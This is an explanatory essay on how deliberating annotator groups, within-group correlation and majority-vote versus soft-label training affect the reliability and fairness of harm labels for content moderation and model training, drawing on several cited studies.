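A group label is more credible if the group would repeat it. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested whether online juries repeat their decisions by reconvening the same jurors on similar cases. The jurors saw each other under new pseudonyms, so they didn't realize they had already deliberated together.

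Juries were as consistent as individuals, though the researchers had reason to expect erratic verdicts because early remarks can send a discussion in different directions. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that 1,403 people took part in 259 trials and that juries matched their earlier decisions about 63 percent of the time, compared with about 46 percent when the researchers combined the votes of people who had not deliberated. JD Supra doesn't explain what counted as a match, so the difference is more informative than either number.

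A panel's majority vote without discussion can be less consistent than the votes of its individual members. Suppose three members of a panel lean towards "harmful" and two towards "harmless", and each has an 80 percent chance of voting the same way on a similar case. The panel has only about a 65 percent chance of reaching the same majority, because one or two changed votes can reverse a close result. If discussion brings all five members to "harmful", more of them can change their votes without changing the majority.

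Hu and colleagues found that the juries were consistent partly because of this kind of group polarization, as discussion hardened the initial majority's opinion. A jury that amplifies the same prejudice every time is also consistent, so JD Supra's conclusion that lawyers should perhaps trust deliberation more goes too far for moral labels.

The experiment also tested whether a jury agrees with itself, but a project usually needs to know whether another group would agree with it. A project can test this by giving the same item to several groups that share no members and have no contact with each other. If one group decides that the comment about the Church is harmless and two decide that it is harmful, the label depends on who was in the group.

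Matching verdicts from a few groups are limited evidence that other groups would agree. If 60 percent of all possible groups would call a comment harmful, three independent groups would still all give the same label 28 percent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Running several groups on every item would be expensive, so a project could do it only for a random sample and for items with serious consequences. A cheaper check is to compare the labels with those of someone outside the groups. *Beyond the Keyword* compared its finished labels with those of an additional annotator on a random sample, and *DeliChess* did something similar with 12 dialogues.

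### How many independent labels a project has

Annotators who have talked to one another no longer provide independent evidence. If one member misreads a policy and convinces two others, the project has three wrong labels from one mistake. Statisticians measure how similar labels are within groups with the within-group correlation. It is 0 if labels from the same group are no more alike than labels from different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same label while groups differ.

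The variance of an average shows how much this matters. Suppose each label has variance σ² and any two labels in a group of *m* people have correlation ρ. Adding the variances and covariances and dividing by *m*² gives:

Variance of the group's average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent labels, the variance would be σ²/m. The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. For groups of three with a correlation of 0.6:

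Design effect = 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2

If 300 annotators confer in groups of three, their labels carry about as much information as 300/2.2, or 136, independent labels. If 60 percent call a comment harmful, an analyst who treats all 300 labels as independent would report a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. The correct margin is √2.2 times as large, or about 8.2 points.

| Arrangement of 300 annotators | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
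|---|---|---|
| Labelling alone | 1.0 | 300 |
| Groups of three, correlation 0.6 | 2.2 | 136 |
| Groups of three, correlation 1 | 3.0 | 100 |
| Groups of ten, correlation 0.6 | 6.4 | 47 |

Large groups are more likely to include several people with a minority view, but they leave a project with fewer independent labels.

To estimate the correlation for one item, the project needs several groups that discussed it. With only one group, it can't tell whether the members agree because they talked or because the item is easy. It should also calculate the correlation among the first private labels, because members drawn from one region may give similar labels before anyone speaks, and groups deliberately formed from people with opposing labels will start with a negative correlation. The increase after discussion, minus any change in the control arm, is the part due to contact.

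A simple analysis treats each group's average as one observation, so the 300 annotators provide 100 data points. This corrects the margin of error but not bias. If discussion makes all 100 groups a point stricter, adding another 100 groups will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be a point too strict.

### Training on one label or on the distribution

Whoever trains a model on the finished labels has to decide how to handle the remaining disagreement. They usually take a majority vote. The alternative is to train on the distribution of labels, which machine-learning researchers call a soft label.

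The two give a model different targets. Of the thirteen annotators who labelled the comment about the Church, eight called it harmless, or 62 percent. Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, a penalty calculated from the probability the model gives to each label:

Penalty = −Σ (target share × ln of the model's probability)

| Model's probability of "harmless" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the label distribution |
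|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.78 |

The penalty under the majority label falls as the model becomes more certain that the comment is harmless, but under the distribution of labels it is lowest when the model's probability matches the annotators' 62 percent. The penalty is then large when the model is nearly certain.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what a majority vote removes from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6 percent of the disagreements were over whether a post was hate speech or merely offensive.

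Most of these disputes seem to come from annotators applying different thresholds to the same insult rather than from carelessness. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and those who disagreed had highlighted largely the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was no higher among those who agreed (0.57). However, three annotators per post are too few to rule out mistakes.

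Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a language model in three ways.

| Training method | Accuracy on undisputed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Label distribution | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate prediction for each of 106 annotators, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

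Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training can't repair the damage and that projects should change how they collect labels, for example by replacing the categories with a graded scale of harm. The scale is worth trying, but the test is unfair to the changes in training. Measuring accuracy requires one right answer per post, and on most disputed posts the only candidate is the majority's label, so a model gets no credit for learning the minority's view. The lower confidence is more relevant, since a model should be less sure about posts that divide people. Averaging the 106 predictions also restores much of the majority's influence, as the researchers acknowledge.

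In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how models behaved instead of how well they matched a label. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies and used the toxicity ratings to fine-tune seven models. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than using only the majority vote. Five-point ratings reduced it about 22 percent more than yes-or-no labels, which is a reason to collect ratings even if a project later needs categories.

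The comparison may favour keeping every rating simply because doing so provides more training examples. The full set contained 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 replies, so a majority vote left about a third as many examples. Lower toxicity also isn't the same as representing minority views. Still, training only on unanimous items would have meant discarding about 85 percent of the replies in this study, because people rated them differently.

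To see whose judgments disappear in a majority vote, Oesterling and colleagues compared the implicit safety rules of demographic groups in the DICES conversations with rules learned from the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that identified replies they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. The rules of the largest groups, such as women and white annotators, were closer to the majority's. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that a reply counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. Because the rules can only make a reply less acceptable, this would protect groups that want stricter labels but not those that want more permissive ones.

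Another approach is to choose whose judgments should count. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) introduced "jury learning", which models each annotator and lets users of the system decide the make-up of a simulated jury. In a trial, practitioners assembled diverse juries that changed 14 percent of classifications. Choosing the jury is still a value judgment, but this method makes it visible.

A project that pays its suppliers according to agreement scores gives them a reason to drop dissenting annotators. Munir and colleagues go further and argue that high agreement scores require a project to eliminate divergent annotators or labels. This is too strong, since detailed guidelines can also raise agreement, as they did for hate speech on Twitter.

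Whether to train on one label or on the distribution of labels depends on what the labels record. If five of thirteen annotators misread a clear policy, a model trained on the distribution learns to repeat their mistake 38 percent of the time. For policy labels, the project should therefore correct such errors and train on one label, while keeping the rest on file. For labels that record opinion, it should train on the distribution of first private labels. If five of thirteen annotators privately label a comment harmful and three of them give way in discussion, a model trained on the later labels will learn that 15 percent of people find the comment harmful, instead of 38 percent.

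Considered verdicts are harder, because the project has to choose between the final private labels and the group label. Averaging is a poor substitute for either when people judge by different principles. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* argues that averaging psychiatrists' ratings can't reconcile their different clinical philosophies. If half of a panel rates a chatbot's reply 2 for safety and half rates it 8, a model trained on the average of 5 learns a standard that nobody on the panel holds.
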